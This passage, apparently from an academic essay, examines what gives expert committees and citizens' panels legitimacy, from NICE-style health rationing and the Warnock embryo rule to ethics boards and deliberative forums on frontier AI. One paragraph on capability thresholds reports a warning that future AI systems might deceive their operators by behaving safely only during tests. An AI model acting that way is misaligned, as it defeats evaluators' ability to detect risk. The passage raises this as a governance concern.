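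Badano rejects the defence that such a calculation respects everyone by counting each person's well-being equally. One person can also count all of their own interests equally, Badano argues, so equal counting does not amount to treating people as separate. A committee also can't use Rawls's objection to exclude cost-effectiveness as irrelevant, because cost-effectiveness is plainly relevant to spending a limited budget well. Badano therefore concludes that the scheme needs stricter limits.

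The objection seems right about the hundred patients, but it is a weaker argument against considering costs at all. Refusing to fund the chemotherapy may protect someone with a strong individual claim, such as a patient who needs heart surgery, even though nobody on the committee knows that patient's name.

Badano also objects to how committees weigh relevant reasons. Given a long list of considerations and no rule for combining them, members rely on intuition, which can hide habit or pressure from drug companies. Daniels answers that a health service learns from a public record of cases and, over time, develops reasons it could not have written down in advance. Such a record would help outsiders spot bias, but it may not stop a committee from changing its mind without a good reason. Rid imagines a provider that funds the chemotherapy for the first half of the year, to give patients a chance,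 then refuses it in the second half because other treatments do more good. Each decision could pass the relevance test on its own. She would add a requirement of consistency, and one of impartiality to deal with conflicts of interest.

### Who speaks for fair-minded people

Whoever applies the relevance test also decides what a fair-minded person would accept. This resembles the difficulty with Gregg's "unreasonable" views, although here the people deciding are more likely to be officials or doctors than a majority of voters. Daniels treats religious reasons as irrelevant, along with the mere fact that a decision leaves somebody worse off. A patient with a religious objection could therefore receive a public explanation and an appeal hearing but have no admissible argument to make there.

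In Ontario, expert panels helped set priorities for a programme to shorten waiting times. *Public involvement in the priority setting activities* assessed the programme against the four conditions and found that the panels mostly relied on justifiable factors, including scientific evidence. But the public took no part in the decisions, so nobody could tell whether they would have chosen the same reasons as the experts and applied them in the same way. The study counted the relevance condition as only partly satisfied.

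Daniels does not make public participation a condition of a fair process. He thinks members of the public on a committee cannot make its decision legitimate by representing others, because no constituents elected them or could recall them. They are useful if they raise reasons that the experts overlooked or make the process more visible. For a lesson in how to involve them well, he draws on a study of two committees on new medical technologies, in which the single lay member of the cardiac committee was less effective than the three on the cancer committee.

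Rid replies that democracies do have ways to represent the public, and that their imperfections are no reason to reject them, just as people don't abolish criminal courts for sometimes convicting the innocent. She would require health providers to involve the public and to actively tell people about decisions, since patients cannot appeal against a policy they have never heard of.

Hutton Ferris and Kniess accept Daniels's premises for the sake of argument and find that these premises only weakly support citizens' assemblies. Most assemblies get little press coverage, so they do little for publicity. On some subjects, such as rules for using antibiotics in hospitals, experts are likely to produce more of the relevant reasons than lay people. A panel of 10 to 25 citizens meeting over several weekends costs £30,000 to £100,000, and a further panel may add little once the main reasons are public.

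Daniels is probably right that a few lay members cannot consent on behalf of everyone else. But the Ontario case shows that lay participation is needed for another reason. If a decision is supposed to rest on reasons that patients could accept, the experts should find out whether patients do accept them. A small panel can at least reveal when a reason that seems obvious to doctors is unacceptable to nearly everyone else.

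### Norwegian cancer doctors

According to *Does accountability for reasonableness work?*, a plan for a study of English health bodies, Daniels and Sabin make a claim about what people should accept, but they also expect the process to make decisions more acceptable to those affected. In *Rationing cancer treatment*, Feiring and Wang (2018) examined how such decisions appear to the doctors who carry them out. In 2015 they interviewed twelve experienced Norwegian specialists in breast and prostate cancer. Norway had just introduced a central system in which the chief executives of its four regional health authorities decide which new drugs public hospitals may use. The system had reviewed 25 cancer drugs for 40 uses and rejected 18 of them.

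All twelve doctors agreed that the country had to set priorities by explicit criteria. One said that an oncologist could not selfishly demand a treatment costing two million kroner for each year of life gained. Some were less willing to accept a refusal when they had a patient in front of them, and described getting around refusals by enrolling patients in clinical trials or mentioning private care. They complained that the chief executives did not consult medical specialists and that there was no formal appeal. Several distrusted decisions based on secret prices, and one said the secrecy "seems corrupt".

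Most of these complaints match conditions that the Norwegian process failed to meet, which fits Daniels and Sabin's account. The support is weak, however, because Feiring and Wang used the four conditions to plan the interviews and sort the answers. They also chose the twelve doctors for their experience, partly on the recommendation of other participants, so the doctors may not be typical. Without a comparison group, nobody can say how much an appeals process would have helped.

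Even a perfect process would probably have left some complaints unresolved. The doctors disputed the weight given to cost-effectiveness, and many objected that rich patients could still buy refused drugs while poor patients could not. Feiring and Wang conclude that some clinicians may reject limits however fair the procedure is. If so, perceived legitimacy depends partly on what people think of the outcome, and a developer that published its reasons and heard appeals could still fail to persuade the people at risk.

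### Additions for medical AI

Nyrup proposes using the scheme for digital health technology, where lists of ethical principles have the same weakness as the early health commissions. Nearly everyone agrees that a contact-tracing app should do good and respect privacy, but they disagree about how much privacy to give up for better data on an epidemic. Individual consent cannot settle this, because the app works only if enough people use it, and one person should not be able to deprive everyone else of the benefit. Nyrup also rejects simple majority rule. During the AIDS crisis of the 1980s, gay activists opposed reporting infections by name because discrimination made a breach of privacy especially dangerous for them. A majority that did not face this danger could easily have overlooked it.

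Some hospitals and health agencies already have committees modelled on the four conditions. Nyrup suggests widening their remit to digital technology and perhaps requiring technology companies to set up similar bodies. Daniels and Sabin were thinking about how to share a budget fairly and had little cause to discuss privacy, so the list of relevant reasons would have to grow. Nyrup also considers conditions proposed by other writers, which call for input from all affected groups and active steps to offset differences in knowledge and power. A further condition, "socio-technological criticism", would encourage decision-makers to ask whether a technology addresses the right problem and whether it would entrench an existing injustice.

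The publicity condition raises a more technical difficulty when an algorithm helps to make the decision. Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022), in *“Just” accuracy?*, discuss the allocation of donated livers. Most countries have ranked patients by their risk of dying soon, using a score based on three blood measurements. A newer British system uses 28 facts about the donor and recipient to direct each liver to the patient in whom it should last longest, and one can still work out how much each fact contributes. Neural networks may predict survival better, but doctors can't assess how much weight they give each fact. Even if the designers leave out a patient's ethnicity or place of residence, the network may reconstruct it from other data and count it against the patient.

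Rueda and colleagues therefore add explainability to the requirements of a fair process. The philosopher Alex John London disagrees. He argues that tested accuracy matters more, and points out that doctors have long prescribed lithium without fully understanding how it works. Some members of the public seem to share his view. In a study of citizens' juries cited by Rueda and colleagues, most jurors preferred accuracy to explainability for kidney transplants, but not in criminal justice, where they preferred explainability.

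The two sides may be asking for explanations of different things. A transplant service can publish its reasons for choosing an algorithm, including its goal of making livers last longer and its test results, without knowing how the algorithm ranked a particular patient. That might satisfy the publicity condition for the policy, but a patient who wants to appeal against their own ranking needs to know what to challenge. Rueda and colleagues sensibly concede that an opaque algorithm is less troubling if it only sets the order in which everyone is treated than if some patients will get no treatment.

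Liu and Liu (2026), in *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, propose similar requirements without relying on Daniels and Sabin. A regulator may approve an AI system that sorts hospital referrals, and the hospital may confirm that it works, without anyone taking responsibility for justifying its definition of "urgent" to the patients who will wait longer. Liu and Liu call this an "unclaimed decision". They set three minimum conditions: affected people can find out that the system is in use, they have a say before the hospital fixes its purpose and terms, and a named person or body outside the team running it can trigger a review. For systems with serious effects that patients cannot avoid, they would also give representatives of those affected the power to demand reconsideration or pause the system.

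The first and third of these conditions resemble publicity and appeal. The second requires what Daniels left optional, at the stage when objections are easiest to act on. All three proposals for medical AI are still untested. They concern systems that a hospital can describe openly and switch off, whereas a frontier developer may have reasons that are too dangerous to publish or may cause harm that no appeal can reverse.

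## What gives an expert committee its authority

Daniels thinks lay members cannot make a committee's decision legitimate, because no constituents elected them. The same objection applies to the experts, who are also unelected. An oncologist on a NICE committee may know better than anyone else on it how long a drug prolongs life, but this knowledge doesn't give her the right to refuse the drug to a patient.

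A committee might claim authority because its members know the facts, because they are good at moral reasoning, or because someone entitled to decide has given it a mandate. In a dispute over germline editing, a geneticist can say how often an edit damages other genes, and a moral philosopher may notice that an argument against editing would also forbid embryo screening. Neither can order a clinic to stop unless a legislature or another body that can do so has delegated that power to them.

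### Moral expertise

The philosopher Peter Singer made an influential case for moral expertise in 1972. According to Gregg, Singer argued that people who know moral concepts and arguments, and have time to gather information and think, will reach a sound conclusion more often than others. Sanchini (2022), in *Democratic Deliberation and Public Bioethics*, describes what has since become the standard argument. The argument is that bioethicists can spot fallacies, reason consistently, and know the main moral theories and the arguments on each side of familiar disputes.

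Critics answer that bioethicists disagree with one another, so outsiders can't tell which of them are the experts. Sanchini replies that experts disagree in every field, and that nobody has shown that expertise requires agreement. Doctors may try several treatments before one works, yet few people conclude that doctors have no medical expertise. Ethicists may also disagree less than they seem to. The philosopher Terrance McConnell, whom Sanchini cites, points out that followers of rival moral theories accept many of the same rules for different reasons.

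These replies make it plausible that some people are better than others at moral argument. Singer makes the stronger claim that they also reach sound conclusions more often. Patients can judge a doctor's record by how many people recover, but there is no similar way to judge a philosopher's record on embryos, because people who disagree about embryos will also disagree about which answers are right. It is therefore easier to defend asking ethicists to improve an argument than asking them to settle it.

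Writers on bioethics divide along much the same lines, according to Sanchini. Some want experts only to clarify what a dispute is about, because they think most moral disputes would be easy to resolve if both sides agreed on what their terms meant. Others want experts to resolve the dispute themselves. This second role is hard to reconcile with political equality, because an expert who can impose a moral view has a larger share in the decision than everyone else. Constitutional courts do something similar, but their power comes from the constitution and not from the judges' training alone. This weakens one possible defence of the second role, which is that courts interpret the constitution because members of parliament lack the legal training. A law professor may understand the constitution better than any of the judges and still cannot strike down a statute.

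Sanchini also tested how people respond to experts in different roles, using a laboratory experiment on reproductive genetics with students whose initial attitudes matched those of the general population. The students preferred a moderator who only kept anyone from dominating the discussion over one who actively helped them form their views. The style of moderation could also affect the outcome, so an expert with no vote may still have considerable power. The students' preferences are evidence about perceived legitimacy, but they cannot establish which role an expert has a right to play.

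### Authority from the process

*In defence of governance* (Sheehan, Dunn and Sahan, 2017) defends research ethics committees, which must approve many studies of human subjects before the work begins, against social scientists who say that the members have no special moral expertise. Sheehan and colleagues largely accept this point, but they don't think a committee's authority comes from the moral superiority of its members. Gregg quotes them as saying that "it is the decision-making process that is authoritative, not the committee", and that a member who claimed to be an ethics expert could undermine the legitimacy of the arrangement.

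This might explain only why researchers obey, so Sheehan and colleagues separate an institution's right to rule from the widespread belief that it has one. This is close to the difference between procedural and perceived legitimacy. To establish the right, they ask what stake society has in research. Public funding cannot be the whole answer, since private donors pay for some research, and Americans kept worrying about stem cell research after the government withdrew its money. Protecting people from harm is more plausible, but much social research is nearly harmless. They conclude that society has a stake because enquiry is part of a flourishing human life, and society ought to care whether its members flourish.

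In *Response to Sheehan et al's 'In defence of governance'* (2018), the sociologist Martyn Hammersley objected that Sheehan and colleagues had misrepresented some of the main criticisms and had not answered them effectively. They defended their model again in *Reasonable disagreement and the justification of pre-emptive ethics governance in social research* (2018). The step from valuing enquiry to supervising it is open to doubt, since a society that valued enquiry might prefer to leave researchers alone.

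The argument for oversight is simpler with frontier AI. Protecting people from harm is reason enough to oversee a system that could injure people who never used it. The public has a stake in such a system even though private investors pay for it, but that stake does not establish that a particular committee should oversee the developer, or that the developer may choose the committee's members.

Gregg argues that public commissions cannot "operate on a plane above politics", a phrase borrowed from the philosopher Madison Powers. Someone has to decide what kinds of people to appoint and which witnesses to call, and the members bring their own values. A committee that always seeks consensus can get it by leaving out anyone likely to object, or pretend to have reached it. Amy Gutmann, who chaired President Obama's bioethics commission, wrote with a colleague that deliberation had let every member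 and stakeholder contribute effectively. Gregg thinks this is impossible, because people's sex, status and eloquence always affect how others hear them.

If Powers and Gregg are right, a government cannot remove politics from a decision by finding wiser experts. It can still give a committee a legitimate role, as long as the people who appoint its members and act on their advice have to answer to the public for those choices.

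### The Warnock Committee's fourteen days

Britain's rule on embryo research began with a committee of inquiry that the government appointed in 1982, four years after the birth of the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation. The philosopher Mary Warnock chaired the committee, and its members included doctors, a biologist, lawyers and social workers. In 1984 it recommended that nobody should keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than fourteen days after fertilisation.

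The committee had a biological reason for choosing that point. At about fifteen days a line of cells called the primitive streak appears, and soon afterwards the embryo can no longer split into twins, which some people take to be when it becomes a single individual. But the committee's report acknowledged that development is continuous and that there is no single biological stage at which research must stop. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists had proposed seventeen days, when the nervous system starts to form, and other medical bodies had preferred the end of implantation in the womb.

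An embryologist could confirm when fertilisation happens, when an embryo can no longer become twins, and when its nervous system begins to form, but she could not show which of these matters most. Three members of the committee opposed all research on embryos, and they did not need to dispute the biology to do so. The majority chose to allow research up to fourteen days, partly because they thought the public needed a definite limit and days are easy to count.

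The recommendation had no legal force until Parliament acted, and for a time Parliament seemed likely to reject it. In 1985 a bill that would have stopped embryo research won a large majority at its second reading in the House of Commons, but ran out of time. Parliament put the fourteen-day limit into law in 1990. Experts and Parliament divided the work in a similar way much later, when expert panels reviewed the safety of mitochondrial donation before Parliament voted on it.

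For decades the rule barely limited research, because scientists could not keep embryos alive for that long. In 2016 two teams grew them for twelve or thirteen days, and some researchers began to ask for a later limit. The new technique increased the potential benefit to society of relaxing the rule, but it did not show that an older embryo deserved less protection.

### From a test result to a threshold

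A capability threshold for AI also combines measurement with a judgement about what people should tolerate. Suppose evaluators ask people without scientific training to plan the production of a dangerous virus, and 5% produce a workable plan without help, compared with 20% using the new model. Experts then estimate how many people would attempt such an attack, how many would fail in the laboratory anyway, and how many deaths a success would cause. They might conclude that releasing the model adds one chance in a thousand per year of an attack that kills ten thousand people.

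Each step requires expertise, and the later ones also require a good deal of guesswork. But even a perfect final estimate would not settle whether one chance in a thousand was too many. That depends on what the model is good for, who would benefit, whether a safer model could do the same work, and how much risk one group may impose on another. For this reason, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, treat the acceptable level of risk as a normative question, and they consider it extremely difficult.

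Measuring whether a model has crossed a threshold is less reliable than counting days. Schuett and colleagues warn that future systems might deceive their operators by behaving safely only during tests. A committee could therefore set a sensible threshold and still not notice when a model crossed it. Better testing would help with that problem, but it would not settle what the threshold should be.

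### Who appoints the AI experts

Several expert bodies now advise on AI. Most inform governments or companies without having any power to bind them.

| Body | Who appoints it | Must anyone follow it? |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Governments chose the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair; about thirty countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominate an advisory panel | No. It reviews evidence and does not recommend policies |
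| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | The General Assembly, on the secretary-general's recommendation | No. Its mandate excludes telling governments what to do |
| UK AI Security Institute and US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Government departments, which employ the staff | No. They test models but cannot themselves block a release |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI's board | Yes, inside the company. OpenAI said in 2024 that it could delay a release |
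| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta set up the first board through a formation committee; the board chooses later members | Yes, but only on whether particular content stays on Meta's platforms |

The international bodies have the widest mandates from governments and the least power over developers. Their caution about policy is sensible if their job is to establish facts, since countries that would never agree on a pause may still agree on what a model can do. That caution also leaves someone else to choose the threshold. OpenAI's committee can affect a release directly, but its power comes from the company whose model it judges. The board committees that companies promised in the White House accord will have the same limitation.

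### How far the experts agree

The case for leaving more of the decision to experts would be stronger if they reached similar conclusions. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* with a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions anonymously, see how others answered and why, and may then revise their answers. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and asked them about 24 kinds of risk in three rounds between September and November 2025. Of these experts, 214 completed every round. For most questions, experts rated only risks within their own field, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

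To rate severity, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. The highest level, catastrophe, meant something like more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years. If companies and governments added no new safeguards, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With practical and affordable safeguards, five risks remained above 10% and none fell below 5%. The average chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities, such as deception and help with weapons, fell from 21.5% to about 12%.

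The experts agreed most about extreme cases. For questions about who is vulnerable, Saeri and colleagues counted a consensus when at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60% were exactly on it. Where the median was "extremely vulnerable", 81% of ratings met that standard, compared with 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable". Most experts thought users and the wider public were highly exposed, and that the developers of general-purpose AI and the bodies that govern it had the most responsibility for reducing the risks.

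The experts agreed much less about priorities. When each expert chose three top concerns from the full list, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared in only 26.8% of the answers. Random choices would have given each risk about 12.5%. The experts also disagreed sharply on how likely the worst outcomes were, so the 21.5% average for dangerous capabilities does not represent a shared view.

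Saeri and colleagues regard the disagreements about vulnerability as largely empirical, because better evidence could show who is exposed to what, and those about responsibility as largely normative. One normative question is whether the law should hold a company that rents out computers liable for harm done by AI agents running on them. The 272 experts' knowledge of AI would not give their votes on that question special weight. The finding that the public has little responsibility for reducing the risks also does not imply that the public should have little say in how much risk to accept.

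The estimates also have weaknesses. The participants were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and 79% of the sample came from Europe or North America. Such specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do. Saeri and colleagues say that their results are within an order of magnitude of those from forecasting platforms, but a tenfold error could turn 20% into 2%. A committee might reasonably release a model at 2% and hold it back at 20%.

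The scale's designers made some value judgements before anyone answered. They put the collapse of democracy worldwide on the same level as a million deaths, though they admit that the two may not be equivalent. They also raised the financial threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot study, because some AI risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. These choices were reasonable, but another group could have chosen differently and found fewer or more catastrophes. Saeri and colleagues add that a 10% chance of catastrophe would be intolerable under many risk management frameworks. That limit comes from the frameworks and could not be derived from the experts' estimates.

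### Company boards and the charge of capture

Many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that build them, used to work for them, or need their permission to study the models. Critics therefore fear that industry will capture any expert committee, so that its members come to see the risks as the companies do. Even without bribery, a company can choose agreeable members, control what they learn, or ignore them.

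In 2019, Google closed an outside council a week after announcing it, before the council had given any advice. Employees had petitioned to remove two of its eight members. They objected to one, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, largely because of her position on transgender rights. Another member resigned in protest at how Google had set up the council. The dispute was mostly about whose values the council should include, which supports Powers's point that choosing experts is a political act.

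The ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, lasted about three years. In 2022 the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board, and nine of its eleven members resigned. Their resignations drew attention to the plan. But a board whose only power is to resign in protest can use that power only once, and its members give up whatever influence they had when they leave.

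Schuett and colleagues suggest several ways to make a board more independent. A separate committee could choose the first members, who could then choose their successors. The company should not be able to dismiss members for an unwelcome decision. It could fund the board several years in advance through a trust, as Meta does for its Oversight Board, so that it could not threaten to cut the budget after each ruling. Members should also compare what managers tell them with evidence from employees, internal auditors and outside firms. Evaluators working inside AI companies could provide some of that evidence.

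A contract could make an ethics board's decisions binding. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues knew of only one ethics board with that power, Meta's. A company that broke the contract would still face at most a claim for damages, which a very rich developer might be willing to pay to release a model on time. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to accept even this much outside control, and they regard ethics boards as one of several layers of protection.

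Anthropic gave a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company the power to appoint directors, eventually a majority of them. Directors have much more power than advisers, and investors cannot simply vote down the trustees' choices. But when Anthropic described the trust in 2023, the trustees were to choose their own successors, and a large enough majority of shareholders could change the rules without the trustees' consent.

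These measures do much to protect a board from capture by the company, but they can weaken its mandate. Members who choose their own successors and are hard to remove are independent of the company, but also of the people who bear the risk. Having a legislature appoint them would give them a better claim to act for the public, but would also expose them to more pressure from politicians. Schuett and colleagues note that a powerful board would itself need oversight, and suggest that a central organisation could supervise the boards of several companies. The question of who appoints the members would then arise for that organisation too.

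## What public deliberation adds, and whether non-participants accept it

Choosing a citizens' panel by lot avoids part of the problem of who should appoint an expert committee. A company or a minister cannot fill the panel with allies if chance decides who is invited. But someone still has to write the panel's question, choose its witnesses and decide what to do with its report, and a sponsor who controls those steps can influence the result.

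### From the question to the official response

Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026), in *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, describe a panel of about twenty residents that they helped to run in Brussels. The panel considered how a hypothetical AI system should share out electricity during a brownout, when the grid cannot supply everyone in full. The residents had to say which households should get priority, which values should guide the system and what conditions it would have to meet.

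A panel begins with a question, sometimes called its charge. According to Pop Stefanija and Heyman, a suitable question matters to a wide community, forces a trade-off between values and has no clear right answer. The Brussels researchers agreed on their question with an outside organisation they had hired to run the panel. Their scenario assumed that software would allocate the electricity. A resident who thought that elected officials should do it, or that the city should spend the money on preventing brownouts, would have had to challenge the scenario first. Pop Stefanija and Heyman themselves conclude that the panel's format limited the problems residents could raise. A sponsor probably has more influence when the question is set than at any later stage, because a loaded question can determine the answer even if everyone treats the members fairly afterwards.

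Organisers usually draw panel members in two stages. They invite a large random sample of the population, then draw a group from the people who accept so that it matches the population in a few respects, such as age, sex and education. This matching, or stratification, matters because most people decline. Only 3% of the people invited to the G1000, a large Belgian panel, agreed to come. Panels often end up with too many graduates, men and older people.

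Organisers can correct only for characteristics they measure. A panel matched for age but not for trust in technology companies may contain far too many people who trust those companies. Small panels also miss minority views by chance. A view held by 5% of the population would be absent from about 36% of random panels of twenty people, but from fewer than 1% of panels of a hundred.

Ohren, Calderón Lüning and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Efficiency to Deliberation* that deciding which characteristics count is a political choice, though organisers often present it as a technical one. They cite the Global Assembly, a worldwide panel on climate change. Its selection algorithm excluded participants from Pacific island states on grounds of fairness, although those states are among the places that climate change affects most. A panel that mirrors a population gives most of its seats to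 the majority, so the people with most to lose from a decision may get few seats if they are a small minority.

The members then learn about the subject from written material and talks. A sponsor could slant these without stating anything false, for example by leaving out an option or by describing the benefits through patients' stories and the risks through statistics. Organisers can guard against this by asking people who disagree to review the material before the members see it.

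Members can ask witnesses about whatever the briefing left out. In Brussels the hired organisation recruited and briefed the expert witnesses, again with the researchers' agreement. Even independently chosen witnesses may not be enough if the sponsor holds information that nobody else has, such as a company's internal test results.

The members then discuss the question in small groups. A facilitator keeps each group on task and stops confident speakers from taking over. The facilitator has no vote but may still affect the outcome, as Sanchini's experiment on reproductive genetics suggested.

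At the end, the members vote on recommendations or look for wording that most of them can support. The political scientist James Fishkin developed a method called Deliberative Polling, which produces no joint report. Participants answer a questionnaire before and after the discussions, and the organisers publish how the answers changed. This reduces the pressure to agree with the group but gives the organisers more control, because participants cannot recommend anything the questionnaire does not mention.

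Finally, the sponsor responds to the panel's recommendations. Most panels can only advise, so the sponsor may adopt the recommendations it likes and drop the rest. France's government rejected 53% of the proposals from its Citizens' Convention for Climate and weakened or otherwise changed another 37%, according to earlier research cited in *Scaling Up?* (Germann, Marien and Muradova, 2022). In the worst case, which Ohren and colleagues call "tamed consultation", a panel lends symbolic legitimacy to a decision that has already been made. Requiring the sponsor to publish a reason for each refusal would make this harder, though the sponsor could still refuse.

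### How deliberation changes opinions

Many organisers never compare their panel with similar people who did not deliberate, so they can't tell whether the discussions changed anyone's mind or whether opinions were shifting anyway. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2013), in *How Important Is ‘Accuracy’ of Surrogate Decision-Making for Research Participation?*, made that comparison for a question in medical ethics. People with Alzheimer's disease soon lose the ability to consent to research, but scientists cannot make progress against the disease without studying them. Usually a relative consents on the patient's behalf, which is called surrogate consent. As with germline editing, one person accepts a risk for another who cannot be asked.

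The researchers telephoned random numbers around Ann Arbor, Michigan, and reached 2,402 eligible people aged 50 or over. Of these, 700 agreed to take part and 503 completed the first survey. The researchers then split the 503 at random, inviting 212 to a day of deliberation, posting the experts' slides to 141, and giving the other 150 only the surveys. Of the 212 invited, 160 attended and heard two 45-minute talks, one on Alzheimer's research and one on its ethics. The second talk gave the arguments for and against surrogate consent and described abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left black men with syphilis untreated. Participants questioned the speakers and held three discussions in groups of five to seven, each with a trained facilitator.

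In each survey, all three groups read about four imaginary studies and said whether they would want to take part if they could no longer decide for themselves. In the first survey, 92% said they would definitely or probably want to join a trial of a new drug, and 84% a study that required a needle in the spine. Only 55% would want to join a vaccine trial, and 48% an early trial in which surgeons transfer genes into the brain.

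Deliberation made people more willing in all four cases. Answers ran in four steps from "definitely not" to "definitely yes", and the deliberation group moved 0.21 to 0.30 of a step further towards "definitely yes" than the control group. A shift of 0.30 is equivalent to three in ten people moving up one step while everyone else kept the same answer. A month later, the difference was still 0.19 to 0.27. Kim and colleagues counted everyone they had assigned to deliberate, including the quarter who did not attend, so the effect on those who came was probably about a third larger.

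People who only received the slides did not differ reliably from the control group. The experiment supports the day's programme as a whole but can't isolate the effect of talking to other citizens. Discussion might change minds when information alone does not, but people at the session also heard the experts in person and could question them, and some of those at home may never have looked at the slides.

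It is also unclear whether the participants' opinions improved. Participants moved towards the views medical researchers would like them to hold, which could reflect better understanding or a slant in the programme. Kim and colleagues tried to prevent a slant by including a specialist in protecting research subjects and someone caring for a person with Alzheimer's among their advisers, and by having lay people review the talks. But most of the advisers worked in research or medicine, and might have overlooked objections obvious to people outside those professions.

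*Deliberative assessment of surrogate consent in dementia research* reports a parallel experiment that concerned public policy more directly. The participants cared for or made decisions for someone with dementia, and most already supported a policy of letting families consent to research. Support grew among those who deliberated but not in the control group, and the increase was still there a month later, which makes it a better guide to policy than a short-lived change would be.

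Kim and colleagues also asked how much freedom participants would give a close relative to overrule their stated wishes. Before the deliberation, between 57% and 71% would have given some or complete freedom, depending on the study. Deliberation increased this willingness for the spinal study and the vaccine trial. A month later, the increase remained for the spinal study, and willingness had also increased for gene transfer. Many people will therefore let someone else make a choice they would not have made, even about their own bodies. But participants were thinking of a relative they presumably trusted, whereas a citizens' panel consists of strangers.

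### Deliberations on AI

In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents in an industry-wide forum. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* lists Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft as the industry partners. The lab used Deliberative Polling with nationally representative samples, and participants met on an AI-assisted online platform. Academics and nonprofit groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing material for balance and accuracy, and some answered participants' questions.

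The participants were comfortable with agents doing repetitive or low-risk tasks. They were wary of agents handling medical or financial matters, but less so if the agent would protect their privacy and ask for approval before completing an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that they wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. People in both countries also liked agents that adapt to their culture, as long as the agent asks them about it rather than guessing from their location or language.

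These are sensible answers to useful questions about product design. They show that people can set conditions on a technology, whereas most polls only let them accept or reject it. The companies' responses were less impressive. Cohere's chief AI officer said the results underscored the importance of areas the company was already focusing on. Meta called public consultation an important step towards understanding what people expect, but its account did not mention any product or policy it had changed as a result. The lab planned another forum for 2026, with more companies.

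A month earlier, in the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado considered the proposals in a Colorado law on algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people. They discussed the use of AI in workplaces, health care and housing, and the legal responsibilities of the companies that develop and use it. The lab compared them with 273 other Americans and 67 other Coloradans who had not deliberated. This comparison makes the design stronger than that of most panels, but a random sample of 52 has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the lab could detect only large effects in Colorado.

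The obvious audience for a deliberation about a law is the legislators who can amend it. According to the Hoover Institution, two members of Congress attended a symposium on public attitudes to AI that the lab helped to organise in December 2025. They could hear what people had concluded, but had no duty to respond.

AI companies have run several other exercises. Siu (2025) writes in *Let the Public Govern AI* that two Meta forums brought together 1,500 people from six countries to discuss chatbots and agents, and that participants were open to many uses as long as they were properly informed. Another Meta forum asked 550 people in the United States and India about privacy and wearable AI devices (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *AI Wearables*). Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, had about 1,000 people help draft principles for an AI model. Participants proposed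 statements and voted on each other's online, which is closer to an open-ended poll than to a discussion.

Participants in all these exercises considered how a product should behave or how the law should treat people who encounter it. None were asked whether a company should train or release a model that could endanger people who never use it. Participants might handle that question just as well, since it also involves weighing benefits against risks, but the existing deliberations on AI cannot establish that they would.

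### Lafont's objection

If a panel answered a question about high-risk AI, the rest of the public would hear that a hundred strangers had studied the matter and reached a conclusion. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that this would not give the public a good reason to obey. She thinks that letting such panels decide would require everyone else to defer to them blindly.

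Supporters of panels say that a panel mirrors the public because its members are randomly selected, and that its conclusions are better than raw public opinion because the members have studied and discussed the question. Lafont considers these claims hard to combine, because the more the members learn, the less their opinions resemble those of the population they came from. By the end, the panel can tell the public only what some well-informed people think.

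Panel members usually go on disagreeing too. If a hundred people deliberate on surrogate consent and seventy end up in favour of letting families enrol patients in risky trials, a woman who opposes this and learns of the vote doesn't know whether she would have joined the seventy or the thirty if she had taken part. She also did not elect the panel's members and cannot remove them, as with the lay committee members Daniels discussed.

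One could reply that she can learn more from how members changed their minds than from the final vote. If forty members began as opponents and twenty-five became supporters, most of those who started from her position changed their minds. She could take this as evidence that she would probably have done the same. Lafont could answer that a forecast of what someone would come to believe does not give her a reason to believe it now. If the panel's arguments are good, its supporters should use them to try to persuade her.

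That answer is convincing when the panel's decision will bind her, but it seems too demanding when the panel only gives advice. Nobody has time to study every public question, and people reasonably rely on others who share their concerns and have looked into a matter more closely. She would still be free to read the panel's arguments and reject them.

Criminal juries are an imperfect precedent for binding panels, though defenders of such panels might also cite them because the public neither chooses jurors nor can remove them. A jury decides whether one person broke a law that a legislature has already made, whereas a panel on surrogate consent would decide what the law should be. Juries also have a limited task within a larger legal system, in which courts can hear appeals.

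Lafont would keep panels, but have citizens use them to challenge settled majority opinion or to alert the public to questions it has neglected. A panel's conclusion would then start a wider debate rather than replace it. Her objection therefore applies most strongly to proposals to let a panel itself decide whether someone may impose a risk on the public.

Another reply is that people may trust a panel because its members are ordinary citizens. Van Dijk, Pow and Marien argue in *How minipublics can help democracy* that outsiders are more inclined to support a panel and its conclusions when they see its members as "people like them". Germann and colleagues cite research by the same three political scientists which found that people tend to see panel members as more like themselves than elected politicians are. Someone can identify with a person whose judgement is poor, so this does not refute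 Lafont, but it suggests that she may be wrong if she expects the public to regard a panel as just another remote authority.

The public seems to share some of her caution. In *Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal*, Bächtiger reports on experiments in the United States, Ireland and Finland that asked people to compare panels with different features. People found panels moderately attractive but were very reluctant to give them real power or independence. They also wanted safeguards, such as many members or a large majority for any recommendation. Support for powerful panels was higher among people who had taken part in a panel, and among those who trusted other citizens to decide but distrusted politicians.

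### Losing with and without a panel

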